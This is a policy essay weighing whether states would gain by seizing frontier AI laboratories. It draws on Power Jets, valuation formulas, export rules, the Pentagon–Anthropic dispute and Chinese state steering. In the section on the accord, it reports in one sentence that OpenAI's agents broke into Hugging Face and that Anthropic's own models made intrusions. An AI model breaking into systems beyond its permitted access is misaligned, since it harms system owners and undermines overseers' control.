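According to jhallard, no laboratory has a reliable recipe for a better model. Teams choose the settings for a training run partly by feel, and bet that the results of small experiments will hold at a larger scale. Some experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and some ordinary runs fail for reasons that take a long investigation to find. A state can copy the final settings, but the files may not record why the team rejected the alternatives. Officials had the same problem with their own country's records when they needed more Fogbank, a warhead material.

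A laboratory's methods also depend on its business. Customers supply training data, and revenue pays for chips. Better coding models help engineers build the next model sooner. jhallard cites reports that staff at xAI used Anthropic's Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off, which suggests even competitors valued a small advantage in coding. A government that stopped sales to keep a model secret would lose the customer data and revenue, but could keep the coding model.

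Officials would have trouble noticing the damage, because they can check test scores, audits and compliance with rules much more easily than how quickly researchers turn an idea into a working model. A laboratory could pass every inspection while its research slowed down.

jhallard used Meta as an example of what money can't buy. Meta had hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still trailed the leaders in early 2026. That changed on 12 October, when it released a model called Muse Wonder. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, traces the release to a year and a half of rebuilding, which included a $14 billion investment in the company Scale AI and commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars for infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the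 frontier* gives the scores from Meta's own comparison on the Artificial Analysis index. The larger version, Muse Wonder Full, had 56, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

Griffin noted that outside tests had yet to confirm Meta's claims. If the claims hold up even in part, money can apparently buy a place near the frontier. But Meta took about 18 months to get there, and the best Chinese models have been only about six months behind. A state that broke a laboratory and rebuilt it at Meta's speed would lose the lead long before it finished, and it would probably have to offer lower salaries than Meta did.

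### Whether the researchers would leave

AI researchers have threatened to leave together before. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. Microsoft was ready to hire all of them, and many also stood to lose money if OpenAI collapsed. Researchers at a single seized laboratory would also have other employers to go to. If the state seized every American laboratory, they could only go abroad, join a small company with few chips or retire. jhallard says a surprising number of the core researchers have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so retirement is realistic.

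The government could also use visas to put pressure on foreign staff. Anthropic's prospectus lists visa decisions that affect its employees among its political risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that cites Politico. Such pressure might keep some people at an approved laboratory but might also send others to a foreign competitor.

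Some researchers might welcome a takeover. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees might stay with a state project that slowed down, but would probably leave one that raced to build superintelligence.

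Britain's takeover of Power Jets in 1944 provides a historical test. The engineer Frank Whittle had built the company around his jet engine. According to Hansard (1944), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the minister, Stafford Cripps, told the directors that the government would soon take back their factory, which the state had paid for, and offered to buy the company instead. The directors sold, and Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, gives the price paid to private shareholders as about £135,600.

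The team stayed for the rest of the war. Whittle resigned in January 1946, 16 specialist engineers had followed him by April, and industry hired the key people. At the time, the government was turning the company into a research establishment that would not make engines. The minister responsible, John Wilmot, told Parliament that the company's change of role could not have been made in wartime, when the country could not risk disrupting the work (Hansard, 1946). A member of Parliament suggested that the engineers refused to be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants".

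Britain lost much less than Power Jets did. In a May 1946 newspaper article, *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, Shepherd explained that Rolls-Royce, de Havilland and others had learned the technology during the war and were improving on it. Shepherd thought that if Power Jets had stayed independent, it would have kept its monopoly, but jet engines would have advanced more slowly. By the same logic, researchers who left a seized AI laboratory for another American one would take much of its lead with them, so that part of the lead would stay in the United States.

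Power Jets' engineers left when their work changed, nearly two years after the state took over the company. Wartime rules had also made it harder for British workers to change jobs. The American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos likewise kept almost all its scientists during the war. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, was a rare exception. Many of the others returned to universities within months of the war's end. A state can evidently keep talented people when they share its aim and want to finish the job. AI researchers who disagree about whether to build the next model would be harder to keep in peacetime.

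### Investors and customers

Economists treat the risk of seizure as a problem of commitment. Before investors build data centres, a government gains by promising to leave them alone. Once the data centres exist, it may gain by breaking the promise. Investors know this, so they pay less in advance. A simplified valuation formula shows by how much:

value = yearly profit ÷ (r + q(1 − c) − g)

Here r is the return that investors require, g is the growth rate of profit, q is the yearly chance of seizure and c is the share of the company's value that the state would pay in compensation. If r is 12 per cent, g is 8 per cent and nobody expects a seizure, the company is worth 25 times its yearly profit. A 2 per cent yearly chance of seizure without compensation cuts that to about 17 times. If the state would compensate owners for three-quarters of the value, the value falls only to about 22 times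 yearly profit.

So far the political conflicts around Anthropic have not produced the fall in value that jhallard describes. When the June 2026 export order took its best models offline, Fortune (2026) reported the company's latest valuation as $965 billion and said investors might lose enthusiasm. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to about 78 per cent, but raised its median forecast of Anthropic's market value to $1.09 trillion. By October the public offering could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. This is weak evidence about seizure, because the government had only restricted Anthropic, whose products were improving at the same time.

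Anthropic also has more cash than the scenario suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had about $131.7 billion of it. Its cloud contracts come to about $450 billion over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. Spread evenly, they would cost $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so the cash alone would cover two to three years. Annualized third-quarter revenue was about $67 billion. Investors could therefore stop investing without causing an immediate crisis. If a takeover ended most sales, though, taxpayers would have to pay for the contracts.

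Large customers can leave quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models in the about four months since their dispute began. Anthropic lost little money, because government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, and its total revenue still grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter. thezvi considered that growth slow by the company's standards and blamed mainly stronger rivals and models that users disliked. If that is right, customers would probably leave a seized laboratory once its products fell behind, whether or not they minded the new owner.

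### The case for a single project

A national project could pool several companies' chips. If three laboratories with equal numbers of chips merged, the project could train a model with three times as much computing power as any one of them could. At the earlier estimate of how fast effective computing power grows, that is worth about five months of lead. The gain comes only once, and it would be smaller if the chips were too far apart to train one model together or still had to serve customers.

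Merging competing laboratories would also end duplicated work, since they repeat many of the same expensive experiments. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes this argument, but supports a takeover only if the companies first fail in the financial markets. Schneier and Sanders would turn the research teams into national laboratories and run the data centres like water or power utilities. Researchers would get civil service pay, and anyone unhappy with it could go elsewhere. The plan would not help a state that wants to keep a lead secret, because it requires the models to be open and transparent.

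Some of the duplication between companies is also useful. jhallard attributes much of a laboratory's success to luck and says that OpenAI still benefits from an early bet on models that reason. If a single project replaced several companies making independent bets, it might commit everyone to the wrong one.

The strongest reason for a single project is better protection of model weights, because companies may not be able to stop a determined state from stealing them. A project without close competitors could also pause to make a model safer. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends checkpoints at which the project would have to show that it could continue safely, and a board with the legal power to refuse permission. She takes no position on whether to centralize, but warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving the companies alone would.

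jhallard also gives a reason why the takeover argument may expire. Laboratories are trying to automate their own research, and thezvi describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. If it depended on 15 executives who supervised automated research, it would be more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. A patient state could then gain control without losing the lead. By then, however, the weights would contain much of the researchers' skill, so a thief who copied them would gain more as well.

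### Bostrom's alternative to seizure

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies whose shares people around the world can buy should develop AGI, under safety and security rules set by the host government. To make expropriation harder, political leaders would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize these companies or impose confiscatory taxes. The companies would place some data centres, and perhaps copies of the weights, in other countries so that no government could seize everything. Rich and powerful shareholders at home and abroad would also have a personal reason to oppose a takeover.

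He also suggests giving several countries a cryptographic key each, which they would use to send regular signed messages to data centres in the United States. The data centres would keep running only if enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, they would shut down if at least six countries stopped sending them.

Washington would probably reject a system that let foreigners switch off American data centres. Keeping model weights in several countries would also give thieves more targets and conflict with the draft SL5 standard, which calls for isolated buildings. Bostrom accepts that security would limit how far a company could spread its assets. A government would also have the strongest reason to break a promise not to nationalize a company if it believed the company was about to build superintelligence, which is when the promise would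 matter most.

The milder measures could still help, because they lower q, the chance of seizure in the valuation formula, or raise c, the compensation. Investors would then pay more for shares, and the company could buy more chips. The government could still regulate the company, vet its staff and buy its models, much as it does with Lockheed Martin.

### When the gain runs out

The following example uses made-up numbers. Suppose that a takeover adds 4 months of lead once, by stopping a leak, but slows research by a quarter, which costs 3 months of lead every year. Write G for the one-off gain, g for any lead that secrecy adds every year, L for the yearly loss and t for the months since the takeover:

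net gain in months = G + (g − L) × t ÷ 12

If g is zero, the gain is gone after 16 months, and after that the state would have been further ahead without the takeover. Keeping G at 4 and L at 3 gives these results:

| Lead that secrecy adds each year (g) | Net gain after 1 year | Net gain after 3 years | When the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 month | −5 months | After 16 months |
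| 1 month | 2 months | −2 months | After 24 months |
| 2.4 months | 3.4 months | 2.2 months | After 80 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 7 months | Never |

Secrecy lengthens the lead each year only if leaks account for part of the followers' progress. If a fifth of a follower's progress came from leaks, stopping them would put the follower 2.4 months further behind each year. Seizure benefits the state indefinitely only if this yearly gain exceeds the yearly loss. The first row of the table might be acceptable to someone who expects a decisive use for AI within a year, but not to someone who expects the competition to last a decade.

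The results also depend on what would have happened without a takeover. If government help with security could give a private company 3 of the 4 months gained by seizure, seizure itself would add only 1 month, and that gain would last only 4 months. But companies sometimes slow down on their own. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, or about 1.4 months. If the company did this every year and a state project did not, the yearly loss from seizure would fall from 3 months to about 1.6, and the gain would last about 30 months instead of 16.

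A full account also includes what firms lose when the state restricts the models. In the first row, the extra lead falls steadily from 4 months to zero, so it averages 2 months over the 16 months. Let w be the value to the state of holding one extra month of lead for a year, and let u be the amount firms lose in a year. Seizure produces a net gain over that period only if 2w is greater than u. If firms lost $60 billion a year, each month of lead would have to be worth more than $30 billion a year.

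If the state took over one laboratory and the others kept selling, most firms could switch to them, and u would be small. If it took over all of them and ended sales, firms would have to fall back on open-weight models, which would probably hurt cyber defence much more than office work.

| Number | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| One-off gain (G) | The same team of testers tries to steal weights from a company with government help and from a state-run site |
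| Yearly gain (g) | How much longer followers take to match models that developers restrict than models they sell |
| Yearly loss (L) | The time from a research idea to a finished model, and the number of resignations, before and after a laboratory adopts stricter rules |
| Firms' yearly loss (u) | The output of firms that lost Fable 5 in June 2026, compared with similar firms that used other models |
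| Value of a month of lead (w) | Which attacks on defended networks succeed with the leader's model and fail with the follower's |

A government could estimate L before seizing a laboratory. It could pay the laboratory to put some of its teams under the planned rules for six months and compare their progress with the other teams'. The trial would not include resignations over the change of owner, so the real loss would probably be larger.

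## What the United States and China have done so far

Governments know things about AI that outsiders don't, such as the results of classified tests and how often foreign spies get into laboratories, so their actions are some evidence of where an AI advantage comes from. Officials who thought it came from a few secret models would probably keep those models off the market, limit exports of weights, restrict researchers' travel and merge the best laboratories into one state project. Officials who thought it came from wide use would pay for adoption, promote exports and let private companies compete.

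Many acts fit both a belief in secrecy and a belief in diffusion. Under either belief, a state would test new models for dangerous abilities and buy them for its army. An act is informative only if one belief makes it much more likely than the other. Suppose a government that believed in secrecy would let companies publish the weights of strong models 10 per cent of the time, and one that believed in diffusion would do so 80 per cent of the time. If the two beliefs seemed equally likely beforehand, and a government then allowed publication, the chance that it believed in diffusion would be 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. These figures are invented, and real acts are weaker evidence because courts, companies and budgets also constrain what officials do.

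### The ladder of state control

The Cairo Review expects Washington to increase its control in stages, which can be pictured as a ladder:

1. Visibility: companies report large training runs, computing clusters and security incidents, and let officials test their models.
2. Conditional permission: the state has a say in who may use a model and when its developer may release it or publish its weights.
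3. Operational integration: laboratories do classified work at secure sites, and the state gets priority on chips, power and computing capacity.
4. Ownership or direct command.

"Soft" nationalization covers the first three rungs. A company on the third would resemble an arms maker, with private shareholders, security-cleared staff and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. According to the Cairo Review, Washington would consider the fourth only after the others had failed or a crisis had occurred.

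Each level of state involvement makes sense under different assumptions. Visibility helps officials even if rivals catch up within weeks. Conditional permission is useful only if a refusal keeps somebody out for a while. Ownership is useful only if that is true and the laboratory keeps improving under the state.

Governments can also move back down the ladder. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Government shareholdings don't have a clear place on the ladder, since the proposals that Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders made in June 2026 were mainly about sharing AI profits with the public.

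### American plans and export rules, 2024 to 2025

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AI "Manhattan Project" in November 2024. Despite the name, it proposed giving private AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and top priority for defence supplies, which would put them on the third rung. Congress has not set up such a project.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that came closer to treating AI as a secret to be kept. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except to close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, because officials saw no point in withholding something that anyone could download. Its scope would therefore have shrunk as open models improved. In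 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* lists the three orders that came with it. One limited federal purchases to language models that officials considered accurate and ideologically neutral, another sped up the construction of data centres, and the third set up a programme to export American "full-stack" AI, meaning chips, data centres, models and applications sold together. Officials would hardly have subsidized the sale of American models abroad if they thought the country's lead depended on keeping them secret. But the programme doesn't prove that they had given up on control, because Washington could later cut off the exports.

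### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

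In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop these limits. It also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", using a power that Congress had created mainly to counter foreign sabotage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other because the Pentagon was calling Claude both essential and dangerous.

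According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Pentagon's designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

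The threat to use the Defense Production Act fits a strategy of seizing AI, because the government would have ordered a laboratory to change its product. The label fits that strategy badly, because a state that thought one company held an irreplaceable lead would not stop its own army from buying the product. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and by 1 May it had agreed terms for classified systems with xAI, Google and six other companies. It behaved like a large customer in a market where several sellers' products are weeks apart in capability.

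Cyber operations were an exception. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos, and 17 former national security officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in the model when they objected to the label in court.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one version of the designation, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. But on 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld another version, based on a different law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Claude had refused some researchers' questions and might refuse during a military operation, and did not require hostile intent.

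The majority also relied on Anthropic's power to influence the model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that reasoning, almost any software supplier could count as a risk.

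The 17 former officials argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards. They warned that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish any it disliked. On 18 November the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. If the ruling stands, the government can exclude a supplier more easily but gains no power to run one.

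### Who may release a model and who may use it

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

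Trump had planned to sign a stricter draft of the executive order on 21 May. Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him hours before the ceremony. They argued that the draft's 90-day window would slow American laboratories in their competition with China, and he cancelled the signing. Some people in the industry had wanted a 14-day window, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

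The length of the window matters because leads are short. If a review delayed a release by its full length and the lead over open-weight models was four to seven months, the delay would use up this much of the time in which customers could have had something better than the free models:

| Review window | Share of a seven-month lead | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 12% |
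| 30 days | 14% | 25% |
| 90 days | 43% | 75% |

Ninety days is also nearly twice as long as the median record-setting model has kept the top score. But a developer would lose less if it ran its own tests at the same time as the government, and the government would have the model throughout.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration took the much harsher step of imposing export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The order had declined to create a licensing system for new releases, but officials could still use the older export laws. Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to Claude, had reportedly alerted officials to a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The Cairo Review describes cloud companies, laboratories, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising a decision with no settled rule on who had final authority. The Commerce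 Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

The administration presented the review framework to companies on 4 August, three days after its own deadline. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities. Products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Executives said that skipping the voluntary review would be risky if a safety problem came up later. OpenAI had delayed new models while officials finished the framework, so the government already had some influence over release dates.

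The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* suggests that the administration exempted open models to help American companies compete with Chinese ones. Publishing weights is the only kind of release that can't be undone, so a government worried mainly about secrecy would review open models first. The exemption does little harm as long as American open models are no better than the Chinese ones that anyone can download. If an American company published a much better one, it would give away a lead without review. Both the Biden and Trump administrations exempted open weights, though Biden's rule also stopped restricting closed weights that were no better than the open ones.

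Outsiders can't check how officials apply the framework. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not published it. The Standard quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, as saying that the United States still lacks a predictable process set in law, and that a voluntary process for closed models leaves a handful of companies with all the uncertainty.

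### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed intrusions by its own models, Trump signed an accord with the leading AI companies. He called it morally binding. According to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run the controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the teams. The companies gave the government no new power to stop a model release.

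On 3 December US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls and aim to hold a first committee meeting on compliance. The companies will check themselves, using auditors they hire, so the government has reached the first rung only indirectly.

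In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump described its job as coordinating the federal effort to keep America ahead in superintelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Such broad outreach would be odd for a secret project like Los Alamos, though a president who wanted one might well put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge. Trump has not publicly given the force laboratories or chips of its own, and in December its members were following up the accord.

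### China's policy of steering

China's leaders could take over a laboratory more easily than an American president could, but so far they have not. The Cairo Review calls their approach state steering. Officials influence companies through party channels, security reviews, data rules, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned firms and the allocation of computing power. This lets them get most of what they want while the companies stay private.

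China's main programme for spreading the use of AI is "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70 per cent use by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The target is loose, but China's leaders chose to measure success by how many people use AI. The agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies is pressing them to invest in data centres and support open-source projects. The five-year plan to 2030 also calls for the state to buy and lease computing power and evaluate models. The state owns much of the infrastructure, while private firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot build the models.

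The Cairo Review attributes this restraint to fear of damaging the industry, since a takeover could drive away the best researchers in China too. Chinese planning documents emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms. The article also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in weapons work, though outsiders would have trouble detecting such involvement.

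Beijing also lets companies publish the weights of strong models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. This fits a strategy of letting AI spread, but companies that are behind have other reasons to publish. They give away little that the leader doesn't already have, and they reach foreign users without needing the chips to serve them, which Moonshot lacked. China might behave differently if it were ahead. Some Chinese companies already keep their best models closed, apparently for ordinary commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.7-Max.

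Since 2023 China has required developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, so it was on the second rung well before the United States. The requirement is meant to control what models tell Chinese citizens, not to keep weights from foreigners. In 2025 newspapers also reported that officials had advised leading AI researchers and company founders to avoid travelling to the United States. If the reports are right, Beijing was guarding these people and their tacit knowledge while letting companies give model weights away.

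The Cairo Review expects China to take harder measures if a company becomes indispensable and resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident occurs, a crisis breaks out over Taiwan, leading laboratories come to depend on computing power abroad, or American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it expects China to tighten licensing, compel government access and limit foreign use of Chinese models before any formal takeover.

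### The record sorted

| Date | Act | Which picture it fits better | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | US commission calls for an AI "Manhattan Project" | Secrecy | Advice that Congress has not followed |
| Jan 2025 | US licence rule for exports of closed weights | Secrecy | Withdrawn before companies had to comply |
| Jul 2025 | US AI Action Plan and export programme | Diffusion | Still policy |
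| Feb 2026 | Pentagon threatens to command Anthropic under the Defense Production Act | Secrecy | Pentagon used the label instead |
| Mar 2026 | "Supply chain risk" label | Neither | Courts split; Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
| Jun 2026 | US order on voluntary early access | Either | Framework finished in August, unpublished in September |
| Jun 2026 | US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Secrecy | Lifted after 18 days |
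| Aug 2026 | US exempts open models from review | Diffusion | Part of the framework |
| Sep 2026 | US accord on self-policing | Diffusion, weakly | First deadlines on 31 December |
| Oct 2026 | US Super Intelligence Force | Either | Working on the accord in December |
| Since 2023 | Chinese registration of AI services | Either | In force |
| Since 2025 | Chinese "AI Plus" targets | Diffusion | Run to 2030 |
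| 2025–26 | Chinese developers publish strong weights | Diffusion, weakly | Continued at least into August 2026 |
| 2025 | Reported Chinese advice against US travel | Secrecy | Unconfirmed |

The American measures that best fit a policy of secrecy were the shortest-lived. Officials never enforced the rule on weights, and they dropped the restriction on Fable 5 within three weeks. Both governments have continued their efforts to spread AI. But no government had publicly concluded during this period that a model could decide a war, and a sudden jump in ability might quickly change the pattern.

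The table would not show a secret state project. Some of what Washington does is already hidden, since the June order relies on classified tests. A frontier project would still be hard to conceal, because its data centres would draw a conspicuous amount of power and the few hundred best-known researchers would have to leave their jobs.

### The public case for and against control

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. Thierer argues against every rung that involves officials choosing between companies or products. He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and doubts that officials could do it as well.

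His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airline routes and fares. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of it in the 1970s. Kahn concluded that the board had come to protect existing airlines so thoroughly that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers. By analogy, an agency that depended on a few AI laboratories for its models might start to protect those laboratories from newcomers, even if it owned none of them.

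Thierer also warns about small government stakes in companies. He cites the administration's special share in U.S. Steel, which it used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An official with similar influence over an AI company could press it to change what its chatbot tells people about politics. Thierer recommends broad taxes and general regulation instead. His evidence comes from airlines, broadcasting and steel, and he says little about foreign spies. Someone who thinks a stolen model could decide a conflict would accept most of his points about competition and still want the state to guard the model's weights.

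Ackerman, writing in October, argues for nationalization on grounds of trust. He attacks a draft bill promoted by Anthropic under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to cause any lesser harm. That reading is unfair, because the threshold is for blocking releases and other laws would still apply below it. He also cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The public can't see inside the laboratories, he writes, so it can't tell whether they are building something catastrophic or inflating their value before selling shares.

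This argument doesn't depend on excludability. Even if China caught up within a month, Ackerman could still say that private owners should not decide how much danger the public accepts. But a change of owner would not make the same model safer. To make it safer, the state would have to slow development or run the laboratory more carefully, and it could pass a law requiring a private company to do both.

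### Why ownership has stayed private

One reading of the record is that states want a say over who gets AI and when, and don't much care who owns the companies. The June order, the restriction of Fable 5 and Chinese registration fit this reading. The Pentagon dispute fits it less well, because the Pentagon wanted to remove a supplier's limits on the Pentagon's use of the model and was not disputing who else could buy it. The exemption for open models also counts against it, because Washington gave up its say over releases that cannot be reversed. Governments may also have left ownership alone for reasons unrelated to where the lead lies.

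The law is one obvious reason the United States has not seized its AI laboratories. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. The Cairo Review adds unresolved questions of liability, intellectual property and antitrust law. But Chinese leaders face much weaker legal limits and have not seized their laboratories either, so American law can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect because China has been behind in AI and so has had less of a lead to protect.

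Lobbying affected the details. Trump dropped the 90-day draft after calls from men with money in the industry. But lobbying can't explain the acts that companies opposed, such as the label on Anthropic and the Fable 5 controls. Its influence is also hard to separate from Trump's own beliefs, because the callers told him that delay would help China, which is close to the diffusion argument, and he may have agreed. In late July he told reporters that he didn't want restrictions to leave the United States second to China.

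Cost is the third possibility. If Anthropic were worth the $2 trillion suggested for its public offering, buying it would cost about as much as two years of the American defence budget, and the government would also take on its cloud contracts. Even a government stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year would resemble a bailout, according to Fortune (2026).

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If cost is holding Washington back, a collapse in AI share prices should make a takeover more likely, and Schneier and Sanders have proposed one in that event. If the law is the obstacle, officials would act soon after Congress gave them the power. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. If lobbying explains the restraint, new rules should weaken whenever the companies object, regardless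 of the latest test results. If officials believe that the lead comes from wide use, they would leave the laboratories in private hands even if seizing them became cheap and legal.
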